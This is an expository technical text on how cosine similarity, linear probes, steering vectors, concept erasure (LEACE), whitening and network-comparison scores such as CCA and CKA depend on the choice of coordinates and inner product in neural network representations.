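In Cain's experiments, described earlier, the networks' predictions stayed the same, but at a condition number of 20, cosines on CIFAR-10 changed by about 0.08 on average, as did about 23% of each state's ten nearest neighbours. Cosines can change much more at the same condition number. If $D$ stretches the first axis 20 times as much as the second, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ become $(20,1)$ and $(20,-1)$, and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.995.

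### Embeddings trained through dot products

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found a case where training doesn't determine the cosines. Their recommender model learns an embedding vector for each user and each item, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. If we multiply one coordinate of every user vector by a nonzero number and divide the same coordinate of every item vector by it, the predictions stay the same, but the cosines between items can change.

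The penalty used to prevent overfitting determines whether training fixes this scale. One common penalty applies to the product of the two learned matrices, which the rescaling leaves unchanged. If the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. Another makes the similarities between users equal to those in the raw data, with no contribution from what the model learned.

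A second common penalty applies to the user vectors and item vectors separately. If a coordinate's squared entries add up to $p^2$ over the users and $q^2$ over the items, multiplying the user entries by $c$ and dividing the item entries by $c$ changes its penalty to $c^2p^2+q^2/c^2$. This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which fixes the scale of each coordinate. Only rotations remain free, and they preserve cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are also the best measure of similarity.

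Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. With 50 coordinates, the similarities between items differed greatly across three rescalings of the first model and the unique solution of the second. They compared the results visually, without a numerical score. They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties. They suggest training on cosine similarity directly, or multiplying the embeddings back into predictions and comparing those.

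*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem is the training objective. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, as contrastive methods such as CLIP do, a rescaling would usually break that constraint. Normalizing the vectors after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scales have already affected their directions.

The proof that this removes all the freedom has a gap. The items $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ have cosine 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and the second by $\sqrt{0.5}$ keeps both at length 1 but raises their cosine to 0.5. With enough items in varied directions, no rescaling can change the cosines while keeping every item at length 1. But the predictions are also unchanged by any invertible matrix, and ruling out all of these except rotations requires at least $k(k+1)/2$ items for vectors with $k$ coordinates.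 For 50 coordinates that is 1,275 items, more than the simulation contained.

### Which angles a transformer fixes

Cain's matrix came directly before a linear classifier, which can cancel any invertible matrix. He notes that residual pathways and normalization layers may restrict which matrices can be used in larger models. With RMSNorm, the residual stream allows only orthogonal changes and possibly a uniform rescaling, which preserve the cosine between any two of its states. Cain's result applies more directly to queries, keys and values, whose coordinates can be stretched.

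The cosine between two residual stream states still depends on where one measures it. The states $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have cosine 0 before normalization and −0.8 after normalization with gains 1 and 3. Absorbing the gains into the next weight matrix makes the cosine after normalization 0 as well, without changing any output.

LayerNorm subtracts each state's mean, so adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change what the layers receive, even though this shift isn't an orthogonal transformation. For example, adding 3 to every entry of GPT-2's position embeddings would leave the model's predictions the same. But the same shift would turn the states $(1,-1,0)$ and $(1,1,-2)$, which have cosine 0, into $(4,2,3)$ and $(4,4,1)$, which have cosine 0.87. Subtracting each state's mean before computing the cosine makes the result independent of the shift.

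### Which probes follow the coordinates

Every linear probe $w$ has a counterpart $D^{-\top}w$ that gives the same scores in the new coordinates. A fitting method whose objective depends only on the scores therefore gives corresponding probes in both coordinate systems. Least squares and logistic regression without a penalty on the weights are two such methods.

Most researchers add a penalty proportional to $\lVert w\rVert^2$. As Yao and colleagues point out, this leaves the fit equivariant only under maps that preserve distances. The corresponding readout in the new coordinates has squared length

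$$w'^\top w'=w^\top(D^\top D)^{-1}w,$$

so the same scores now carry a different penalty. Suppose two neurons are exact copies of each other, and that their common value is what the probe should predict. A small penalty splits the weight equally between them. If we multiply the second neuron by 10, the shortest weights that give the right scores are $(1,10)/101$. The second neuron now contributes 99% of every score, although neither neuron has gained or lost any information.

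Leaving out the penalty solves this only if there is a single best probe. Hidden states in language models have thousands of coordinates, and when there are fewer examples than coordinates, many probes usually fit the data perfectly. For logistic regression, the loss then has no minimum, because scaling up the weights always reduces it. The resulting probe therefore depends on the optimizer. In least squares, gradient descent that starts from zero finds the shortest weight vector that fits, so the result depends on the ordinary inner product even without a penalty.

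One can also penalize the variance of the scores, $w^\top\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. The scores are the same in every coordinate system, so their variance is too. The table compares these methods with other common ones, assuming that each has a unique solution and that probes include an unpenalized constant.

| Procedure | What it returns | Changes it follows correctly |
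|---|---|---|
| Difference between group means | Displacement | Affine maps |
| Least squares or logistic regression, no penalty | Readout | Affine maps |
| The same, with a penalty on the length of the weights | Readout | Maps that preserve distances |
| The same, with a penalty on the variance of the scores | Readout | Affine maps |
| First principal component | Direction | Maps that preserve angles |

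### From a probe to a steering vector

Researchers often use probe weights as steering vectors, although a probe is a readout and a steering vector is a displacement. Yao and colleagues cite Bhalla and colleagues, who add both probe weights and steering vectors to hidden states and compare these vectors by cosine similarity. Li and colleagues compare probe weights, differences of means and a third kind of direction for steering a model towards truthful answers.

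A linear conversion has the form $v=Mw$ for some positive definite matrix $M$. For the result to be the same displacement in every coordinate system, $M$ has to change as well:

$$v'=Dv=DMw=(DMD^\top)w', \qquad\text{so}\qquad M'=DMD^\top.$$

Adding the probe weights $w$ directly to a state means choosing $M=I$ in the model's original coordinates. This choice assumes that ordinary length in those coordinates is the right measure of a displacement's size. Among all displacements that raise the probe's score by a given amount, the one along $w$ is shortest in ordinary length, and the one along $Mw$ is shortest if $M^{-1}$ defines the inner product on states.

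A matrix computed from the hidden states can change with the coordinates automatically, as the covariance matrix does, since $\Sigma'=D\Sigma D^\top$. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two groups, uses the readout $w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is now the covariance within each group and $\delta$ is the difference between the group means. Multiplying this readout by $\Sigma$ converts it to a familiar steering vector, $\Sigma w=\delta$.

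The difference can be large. Suppose the groups' means differ by 1 in each of two neurons, which vary independently within each group with variances 1 and 0.01. The probe weights are then proportional to $(1,100)$, because the second neuron's variance is 100 times smaller. Adding the probe weights to the activations would change the second neuron 100 times as much as the first, although the groups' means differ equally in both.

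The length of a steering vector needs a convention too. According to Yao and colleagues, Contrastive Activation Addition, a method that steers with differences of means, gives vectors for different behaviours the same length within a layer. Activation Addition leaves its vectors unnormalized, so the same steering coefficient produces different displacements in the two methods. Li and colleagues normalize their direction and multiply it by the standard deviation of the activations along it. If all activations are rescaled uniformly, the size of the intervention therefore scales with them, but using a probe's weights as the direction still depends on the inner product.

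### The causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) propose an inner product based on relations between concepts. They work at the last layer, where token $y$ has logit $\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)$. Here $\lambda(x)$ is the final hidden state for context $x$, and $\gamma(y)$ is the token's row in the readout matrix.

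Multiplying every $\gamma(y)$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\lambda(x)$ by $A^{-\top}$ preserves all the logits. Adding one fixed vector to every $\gamma(y)$ shifts all the logits for a context equally, so it preserves the probabilities. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't single out an inner product. In a real transformer, normalization prevents most of these transformations from being made by changing the existing weights. But one can still move the final normalization gains into the readout matrix, which can change the angles between token vectors.

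Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". If the difference between the two token vectors points in the same direction $\bar\gamma_W$ for every pair, that direction is a readout for the concept $W$. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are $\lambda^\top(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))$, which is a positive multiple of $\lambda^\top\bar\gamma_W$.

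Two concepts are "causally separable" if they can vary freely. Gender and language are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A steering vector $\bar\lambda_W$ should raise the score for its own concept and leave every separable concept $Z$ alone:

$$\bar\lambda_W^\top\bar\gamma_W>0, \qquad \bar\lambda_W^\top\bar\gamma_Z=0.$$

A causal inner product makes the readouts of separable concepts orthogonal, so that $\bar\gamma_W^\top M\bar\gamma_Z=0$. The vector $M\bar\gamma_W$ then satisfies both conditions. If there are enough separable concepts for their readouts and $\bar\gamma_W$ to form a basis, the conditions completely determine the direction. $M$ therefore converts readouts into the displacements needed for steering.

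To find $M$ without listing thousands of concepts, Park and colleagues assume that for a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the scores $\bar\lambda_W^\top\gamma$ and $\bar\lambda_Z^\top\gamma$ are uncorrelated. Let the columns of $C$ be the readouts of $d$ mutually separable concepts, scaled so that $C^\top MC=I$. The assumption then says that $C^\top M\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,MC$ is a diagonal matrix, which we can call $S^{-1}$. Substituting $M=C^{-\top}C^{-1}$ gives

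$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)=CS^{-1}C^\top, \qquad C^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}C=S.$$

The inverse covariance of the token vectors therefore also makes these concepts orthogonal. The $d$ diagonal entries of $S$ remain free. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing them and set $S=I$, which gives $M=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$. For the $d$ concepts in $C$, another choice would change only the lengths of the steering vectors, since $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_k=s_kM\bar\gamma_k$, where $s_k$ is the $k$-th entry of $S$.

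This matrix obeys the rule $M'=DMD^\top$, so the conversion gives the same displacement in all linear coordinates. It can also be interpreted without relying on concepts. The matching squared length of a displacement $v$ in the hidden state is $v^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)v$, which is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the logit changes that $v$ causes, so a displacement is long if it changes the logits of different tokens by different amounts. But the covariance weights rare and common tokens equally. Weighting tokens by their predicted probabilities would better reflect the change in the model's output, but would give a different inner product for every context.

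### Tests of the causal inner product

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, including verb forms, gender and translation. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs. For every concept except the one relating things to their parts, the difference between the pair's two word vectors aligned with that direction much more than differences between random words did. The French-to-Spanish direction also separated hidden states for French and Spanish Wikipedia text, while the gender direction did not.

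Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. In LLaMA-2, this was mostly true under the ordinary dot product too, which surprised Park and colleagues. The causal inner product still improved on it, for instance by removing a spurious overlap between word frequency and many other concepts. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product did not reflect the concepts' meanings, but the concepts were still nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product.

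For steering, Park and colleagues added the converted gender direction to the final hidden state after "Long live the". As they increased its strength, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word. Adding the direction raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but hardly affected those of "King" against "king". Because no layers follow the final hidden state, adding $\alpha\bar\lambda_W$ changes the log odds of two tokens by exactly $\alpha\bar\lambda_W^\top$ times the difference of their vectors. The steering test is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem, since it mostly checks the orthogonality measurements again. They leave intermediate layers to future work.

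*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Park et al., extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and tests it on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the same inner product to place contexts and tokens in a shared space.

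*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats the follow-up's analysis on concepts that should behave differently. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to words for sadness, although one might expect opposites to have a negative inner product. Categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster" and "penguin", gave the same pattern, and so did a random, untrained readout matrix.

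This is partly because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost orthogonal. In LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.016. Using the inverse covariance also spreads the token vectors evenly in all directions, which removes most of the structure that could make them overlap.

The same objection applies to some of the overlaps that Park and colleagues found. If all token vectors were random, exactly orthogonal and equal in length, the differences "adding" minus "add" and "added" minus "add" would still have cosine 0.5 because they share a word. So related verb forms should overlap even in an untrained model, to the extent that their word lists coincide. Near-orthogonality is therefore poor evidence that this inner product reflects what the model learned. The alignment of separate word pairs is better evidence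 that the concepts have directions, since random vectors would not produce it.

### Erasing a concept without choosing an inner product

Researchers sometimes remove a concept from a network's hidden states to see whether the network's behavior depends on the concept. The usual method is an orthogonal projection, which subtracts each state's component along the concept's direction. That component depends on the choice of inner product.

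*LEACE* (2023) defines a concept as erased when no linear classifier can predict it better than a constant guess. The paper proves that this holds exactly when all classes have the same mean hidden state. Equal means are sufficient because, for a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all the means are the same, the classifier can't do better than giving the same answer for every state.

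For a concept with two classes, a linear map $P$ applied to centred states achieves this exactly when it sends the difference of means $\delta$ to zero. Many maps do. LEACE chooses the one that changes the states least on average, and for two classes it is

$$P=I-\frac{\delta\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

LEACE's map $P$ measures the concept with the readout $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ and subtracts that amount of the displacement $\delta$. An orthogonal projection would use $\delta$ for both steps. When activations are transformed by an invertible matrix $D$, the displacement becomes $D\delta$ and the readout becomes $D^{-\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, so $P'=DPD^{-1}$, which is the same edit in the new coordinates.

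*LEACE* proves that the map that changes the states least is the same for every inner product, so the formula doesn't need to contain one. Any squared length is a sum of squared readouts. For each readout $u$, the linear score closest to $u^\top h$ on average, among those uncorrelated with the concept, is $u^\top Ph$, with the same $P$ for every $u$. Since $P$ minimizes each term of the sum, it minimizes the whole sum, whatever readouts the inner product contains.

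For example, let the concept $z$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $s$ be an unrelated quantity with mean 0. Suppose the hidden state is $(z,\,z+s)$. The means differ along $(1,1)$. An orthogonal projection removes that direction and leaves $(-s/2,\,s/2)$. The first neuron alone measures $z$, so LEACE subtracts $z$ from both neurons and leaves $(0,s)$. If we multiply the second neuron by 10, project orthogonally and convert back, the result is about $(-0.99s,\,0.01s)$. All these edits remove $z$, but the effect of the orthogonal projection on $s$ depends on the coordinate system.

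The choice of projection made a large difference in language models. *LEACE* reports erasing part-of-speech information before every layer and measuring the loss in bits per byte. For LLaMA-7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an earlier method that ignores correlations between coordinates. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. A researcher who used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

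Even LEACE may do more than remove the concept when it is applied at every layer. Using it this way to remove part-of-speech information from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model raised the loss to 3.20, above the 2.66 from predicting tokens by their frequencies alone. Losing this information should not make a model do worse than frequency-based prediction, so the edits probably also pushed the later layers into states they could not handle.

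In a smaller test on BERT, a linear classifier could predict a person's gender from their biography no better than chance after LEACE was applied. Accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between women and men in how often the profession classifier was correct fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 after that classifier was retrained on the edited states.

LEACE makes the class means equal, but the classes can still differ in other ways. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank members of one class above members of the other. If one class has scores −1, −1 and 2 and the other has only zeros, both means are 0, but the second class has the higher score in two thirds of the pairwise comparisons. The means can also be equal overall but differ within each profession. These limits are the same in every linear coordinate system,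 so LEACE can pass the coordinate test without erasing the concept completely.

### Whitening

LEACE finds its map by whitening the states, projecting orthogonally, and undoing the whitening. Whitening multiplies centred states by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which gives them variance 1 in every direction. Cain proposes it as a standard coordinate system for measuring similarity. The cosine between whitened states uses the inner product $u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$, and

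$$u'^\top\Sigma'^{-1}v'=u^\top D^\top(D\Sigma D^\top)^{-1}Dv=u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v.$$

Whitened cosines are therefore the same in every linear coordinate system, and centring also removes the effect of shifts. The axes can still be rotated after whitening, so whitening determines angles but gives no information about individual neurons.

Angles measured after whitening depend on the dataset, so anyone who reports a whitened cosine has to name the population of inputs. For example, the states $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have a whitened cosine of 0 if the two neurons vary independently with variance 1. If the researcher adds inputs that raise the first neuron's variance to 4, the whitened cosine becomes −0.6, even though the network and the two states are unchanged.

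Whitening also treats all variation as equally important. In Cain's digits network, the variances along different directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretches the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest. This adds magnified noise to the distances if later layers don't use the weakest direction, but if they rely on small differences there, ordinary distances would have hidden them. The covariance can't distinguish these cases because it contains no information about how later layers use the states. The same uncertainty applies to whitening activations before training a sparse autoencoder.

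Whitening removes all the geometry when there are too few examples. If the number of states $n$ is at most the number of coordinates $d$, and the states are linearly independent, centring and whitening them gives every pair the same cosine, $-1/(n-1)$, whatever the states were. A few thousand prompts are therefore not enough to estimate whitened similarities for a language model with 4,096 coordinates. *LEACE* used about four million tokens to fit its maps. A similar problem affects comparisons between two networks under arbitrary linear maps.

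## Comparing the representations of two networks

To find out whether two separately trained networks have learned similar things, researchers run both on the same $n$ inputs and record the activations of one layer in each. This gives a matrix $X$ for the first network and a matrix $Y$ for the second, each with one row per input and one column per neuron. Row 5 comes from the same input in both matrices, but neuron 12 in one network does not correspond to neuron 12 in the other, and the layers may have different widths.

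A researcher measuring cosine similarity within one network can at least use the coordinates that training produced. Two networks have no shared coordinates, so any similarity score has to treat some different activation matrices as equivalent, and choosing a score means choosing which coordinate changes to ignore.

### Three scores

Hidden states are now the rows of $X$, so a change of coordinates multiplies $X$ on the right, giving $X'=XA$. The three scores below all first subtract each column's mean, which removes any constant shift of the hidden states.

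Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in $X$ and a weighted sum of the neurons in $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the columns of $Q_X$ are an orthonormal basis for the space that the columns of $X$ span, and likewise for $Q_Y$, the correlations $\rho_i$ are the singular values of $Q_Y^\top Q_X$. A common summary is their mean square,

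$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac1p\sum_i\rho_i^2=\frac{\lVert Q_Y^\top Q_X\rVert_F^2}{p},$$

where $p$ is the width of the narrower layer and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The columns of $XA$ span the same space as those of $X$, so no invertible linear map changes the score.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables. The table $XX^\top$ holds the dot product between the first network's states for every pair of inputs, and $YY^\top$ holds the same for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

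$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

An orthogonal map leaves every dot product unchanged, and a uniform rescaling cancels in the fraction, but stretching one direction more than another changes the score.

Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set of states to bring it as close as possible to the other, and measures the distance that remains. For layers of equal width,

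$$d(X,Y)^2=\min_{Q\in O(p)}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_*,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Uniform rescaling changes this distance. It doesn't change the angular version, $\arccos\big(\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_*/\lVert X\rVert_F\lVert Y\rVert_F\big)$.

The table shows how the scores differ when a layer is compared with altered copies of itself. The layer has two neurons, whose activations on four inputs are $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,1,-1)$.

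| Alteration | $R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}$ | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance | Procrustes angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the states | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0° |
| Multiply both neurons by 3 | 1 | 1 | 5.66 | 0° |
| Multiply only the first neuron by 3 | 1 | 0.78 | 4 | 26.6° |
| Replace the second neuron with $(1,-1,-1,1)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.83 | 60° |

CCA doesn't change under invertible linear maps, but CKA can change drastically, although Cain suggests that both compare quantities that "tend to remain more stable" under these maps. If a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance and we multiply one of them by a very large number, the CKA between the layer and its stretched copy approaches $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$, even if the next layer undoes the stretch and every output stays the same. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed CKA for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network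 Representations Revisited*, and they consider its lack of invariance under these maps an advantage.

CCA and CKA differ only by a whitening step. If two layers have equal width, whitening both and then computing linear CKA gives exactly $R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}$. Without whitening, each direction counts in proportion to its variance, so CKA mostly measures whether the highest-variance directions agree.

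The right similarity score for a transformer depends on the component being compared. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, the changes of basis that can be absorbed into the weights are orthogonal, so they affect neither CKA nor the Procrustes distance. In an attention head, the output weights can compensate for multiplying the value vectors by any invertible matrix, so the value vectors of two heads that compute the same function can have a low CKA.

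### Too few inputs for too many neurons

Kornblith and colleagues' strongest objection to CCA applies to every score invariant under all invertible linear maps. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are layers of width $p$, and each layer's states for the $n$ inputs are linearly independent, which requires $p\ge n$. Then any such score $s$ satisfies $s(X,Z)=s(Y,Z)$ for every third layer $Z$, so it can't distinguish $X$ from $Y$, even if one comes from a trained network and the other from a random one.

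To prove this, we add $p-n$ rows to $X$ to make an invertible square matrix $\hat X$, and do the same to $Y$ to get $\hat Y$. Let $A=\hat X^{-1}\hat Y$, which is invertible. Then $\hat XA=\hat Y$, and the first $n$ rows give $XA=Y$, so an invertible linear map can move any $n$ independent points to any other $n$ independent points. Invariance then gives $s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z)$. After centring, the states have rank at most $n-1$, so for CCA the problem begins at a width of $n-1$.

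The score becomes unreliable well before that. For two unrelated layers with random activations, $R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}$ averages $p_2/(n-1)$, where $p_2$ is the width of the wider layer and $n$ is the number of inputs. With 500 neurons in the wider layer and 1,001 inputs, the average is already 0.5.

More inputs would fix this, but Kornblith and colleagues also object to discarding scale. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching the activations changes what a network learns next. They also found that networks trained from different random initializations have similar large principal components. Because CCA discards scale, it gives a pair of networks that agree only in these large components the same score as a pair that agree only in tiny ones.

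They tested the scores on ten small convolutional networks with the same architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 from different initializations. For each layer of one network, they found the layer of another network that scored as most similar and checked whether it was in the same position. Random guessing among the nine layers would be right about 11% of the time.

| Score | Correct matches |
|---|---|
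| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4% |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

SVCCA keeps only the largest principal components before applying CCA, so it is invariant under an invertible linear map only if the map doesn't change which subspace SVCCA keeps. Kornblith and colleagues tried several thresholds for the number of components, and none revealed the layer structure.

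CKA does much better than CCA on this test, but much of CCA's failure may come from the number of inputs. The first layer produces 16,384 numbers per image, and the training set has 50,000 images. By the formula above, even an unrelated layer would score about 0.33 against it. The baseline is lower for narrower layers, so the widest layers can look like the best match for every layer. This would explain how CCA can do worse than guessing.

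The same paper's test on transformers supports this explanation. It used ten translation models with 12 sublayers each and 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of neurons. The mean squared canonical correlation identified the correct sublayer 88% to 95% of the time, depending on where in the sublayer the activations came from. Linear CKA ranged from 74% to 96%. For activations taken after the residual connection, canonical correlation was correct 95.2% of the time, compared with 73.6% for linear CKA.

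The transformer test also shows a weakness of CKA. Linear CKA found 78.6% of the matches just before the normalization gains and 95.6% just after them, while CCA found 87.8% in both places because the gains don't affect it. The gains evidently contain information about which sublayer the activations come from. But an engineer can usually fold them into the next weight matrix without changing the network's outputs, and the higher CKA accuracy would then disappear.

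CKA also needs enough inputs, because its usual formula is biased upward when there are few. For two unrelated layers of $p$ independent Gaussian neurons each, measured on $n$ inputs, the formula gives about $p/(n+p)$. With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.80. The bias is usually smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along a few directions, and there are unbiased estimators of the quantities in the formula. Unlike CCA, CKA can still tell layers apart when there are more neurons than inputs.

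### Scores with adjustable invariance

One response to the theorem is to whiten only partly. Regularized CCA, also called canonical ridge, multiplies the contribution of a direction with variance $\lambda$ by $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)$, so directions with variance far below $\kappa$ hardly count. Kornblith and colleagues show that, with suitable normalization, $\kappa=0$ gives CCA and a very large $\kappa$ gives linear CKA. They don't recommend intermediate values for exploratory work, because the meaning of "similar" then depends on the choice of $\kappa$.

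Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, make the choice explicit. The researcher picks a way to preprocess the activations and a group of permitted alignments, then measures the distance or angle that remains after the best alignment. Allowing only permutations gives a strict comparison that matches neurons one to one. Allowing all orthogonal maps gives the Procrustes distance. For wider invariance, they preprocess the centred activations with

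$$X\big(\alpha I+(1-\alpha)(X^\top X)^{-1/2}\big)$$

before aligning them. At $\alpha=1$ this does nothing, and at $\alpha=0$ it whitens completely, so every invertible linear map leaves the score unchanged.

Partial whitening gives a direction with singular value $\sigma$ the strength $\alpha\sigma+(1-\alpha)$, so the angular score depends on the units of the activations when $\alpha$ is strictly between 0 and 1. For example, multiplying all activations by 100 makes the first term dominate and brings the score close to the unwhitened one. Uniform rescaling does not change the score when $\alpha$ is exactly 0 or 1. A researcher can avoid the dependence on units by fixing the overall scale of the activations first. The same precaution applies to the parameter $\kappa$.

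The permitted alignments must form a group and preserve distances. This guarantees the triangle inequality, so the distance from network A to network C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Clustering methods rely on this inequality, but a common measure, one minus the mean canonical correlation, doesn't satisfy it. In a database of image classifiers, 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of networks violated the inequality under a regularized version of this measure. Taking the arccosine of the mean correlation, instead of subtracting it from one, gives a measure that satisfies the inequality.

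The group of allowed transformations can also be chosen to fit the architecture. A convolutional layer produces a grid of positions with several channels at each. Most scores flatten the grid into one long list, so they treat a layer as equivalent to a copy with its positions scrambled. Williams and colleagues instead define a distance that allows rotations of the channels but keeps the positions fixed. Their distance also stabilized with fewer images, while the distance computed on the flattened grid was still rising at 10,000. In general, the more alignments they allowed, the more inputs they needed for a stable result.

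There is also an argument for allowing only orthogonal maps. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, for suitably normalized layers, the Procrustes distance and the average difference in what linear readouts decode bound each other. A small distance therefore means that linear readouts decode similar information from the two layers on average.

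### Equivalent networks that no linear map connects

All these scores assume that equivalent networks differ by a linear map. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe networks that compute the same function but whose hidden states differ nonlinearly. Their simplest example encodes points $x$ on a circle with four ReLU neurons. The neurons' weight vectors lie 90 degrees apart, and an angle $\varphi$ rotates all four together:

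$$h_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top x),\qquad w_i=(\cos\theta_i,\sin\theta_i),\qquad \theta_i=90^\circ(i-1)+\varphi.$$

A linear readout can recover $x$ exactly for every $\varphi$. Neurons 1 and 3 have opposite weights and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$, so subtracting neuron 3 from neuron 1 gives $w_1^\top x$. Neurons 2 and 4 give the other coordinate. If the readout rotates with the neurons, the network always returns its input, so the input-output function doesn't depend on $\varphi$.

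The similarities between hidden states do depend on $\varphi$. At $\varphi=0$, the inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees each activate a different neuron, so every pair of hidden states has cosine 0. At $\varphi=45^\circ$, each input activates two neurons equally and shares one with each of its neighbours, so neighbouring states have cosine 0.5. For angles in between, neighbouring states have cosine $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$. Linear CKA between the networks at $\varphi=0$ and $\varphi=45^\circ$ on these four inputs is 0.82.

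CCA doesn't solve the problem. The four hidden states are linearly independent at $\varphi=0$, but at $\varphi=45^\circ$ the states for 0 and 180 degrees have the same sum as the other two. No invertible linear map therefore maps one set to the other. With inputs spread evenly over the whole circle, one of the four canonical correlations between the networks is 0.

ReLU networks usually allow only permutations and positive rescalings of their weights. Networks with exactly opposite pairs of weights also allow rotations, but they belong to a measure-zero set of exceptions. Training can come close to such cases. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. They estimated $\varphi$ for each network from its neurons' responses. Among networks with 15 active neurons, CKA fell steadily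 as the difference in $\varphi$ grew (correlation −0.91), while reconstruction error was unrelated to $\varphi$ (0.03).

The effect shrinks when many neurons with broad responses cover the circle. For $n$ neurons like those in the example, with $n$ a multiple of 4, normalized similarities vary with $\varphi$ by at most $\frac2n\tan\frac\pi n$, which is 0.5 for 4 neurons and 0.025 for 16. But the effect stays large when neurons respond narrowly. In some runs, noisy training also aligned 15 neurons along four directions, or a penalty on activity silenced all but four.

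Rotating an image also changed the similarities in three standard pretrained vision models. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth don't claim that these models function the same way when the image is rotated, since recognizing objects may depend on orientation. They also say that sensitivity to $\varphi$ isn't always a fault. A neuroscientist may well want to know that each of the four test inputs has its own neuron at $\varphi=0$, while the code is mixed at 45 degrees. Their result does show that a low similarity score doesn't imply a difference in function.

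### Fixed points in recurrent networks

One way to compare recurrent networks doesn't depend on geometry. A recurrent network applies the same function $F$ at each step to compute the hidden state from the previous one and the current input: $h_t=F(h_{t-1},x_t)$. A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that doesn't change while the input is constant, so $F(h^*,x)=h^*$. Researchers find fixed points by minimizing $\tfrac12\lVert F(h,x)-h\rVert^2$, then compute the Jacobian of $F$ at each one. Nearby states return to the fixed point if all the Jacobian's eigenvalues have absolute value below 1, and move away along some direction if any eigenvalue has absolute value above 1.

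Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, compared the geometry of networks' representations with the networks' fixed points. They trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks, using 30 random seeds for every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four regularization strengths.

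The geometry of the representations depended heavily on the networks' architecture and activation function. SVCCA grouped the networks by these two properties in every task, and CKA gave similar results. In one comparison, trained ReLU networks were closer under SVCCA to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks.

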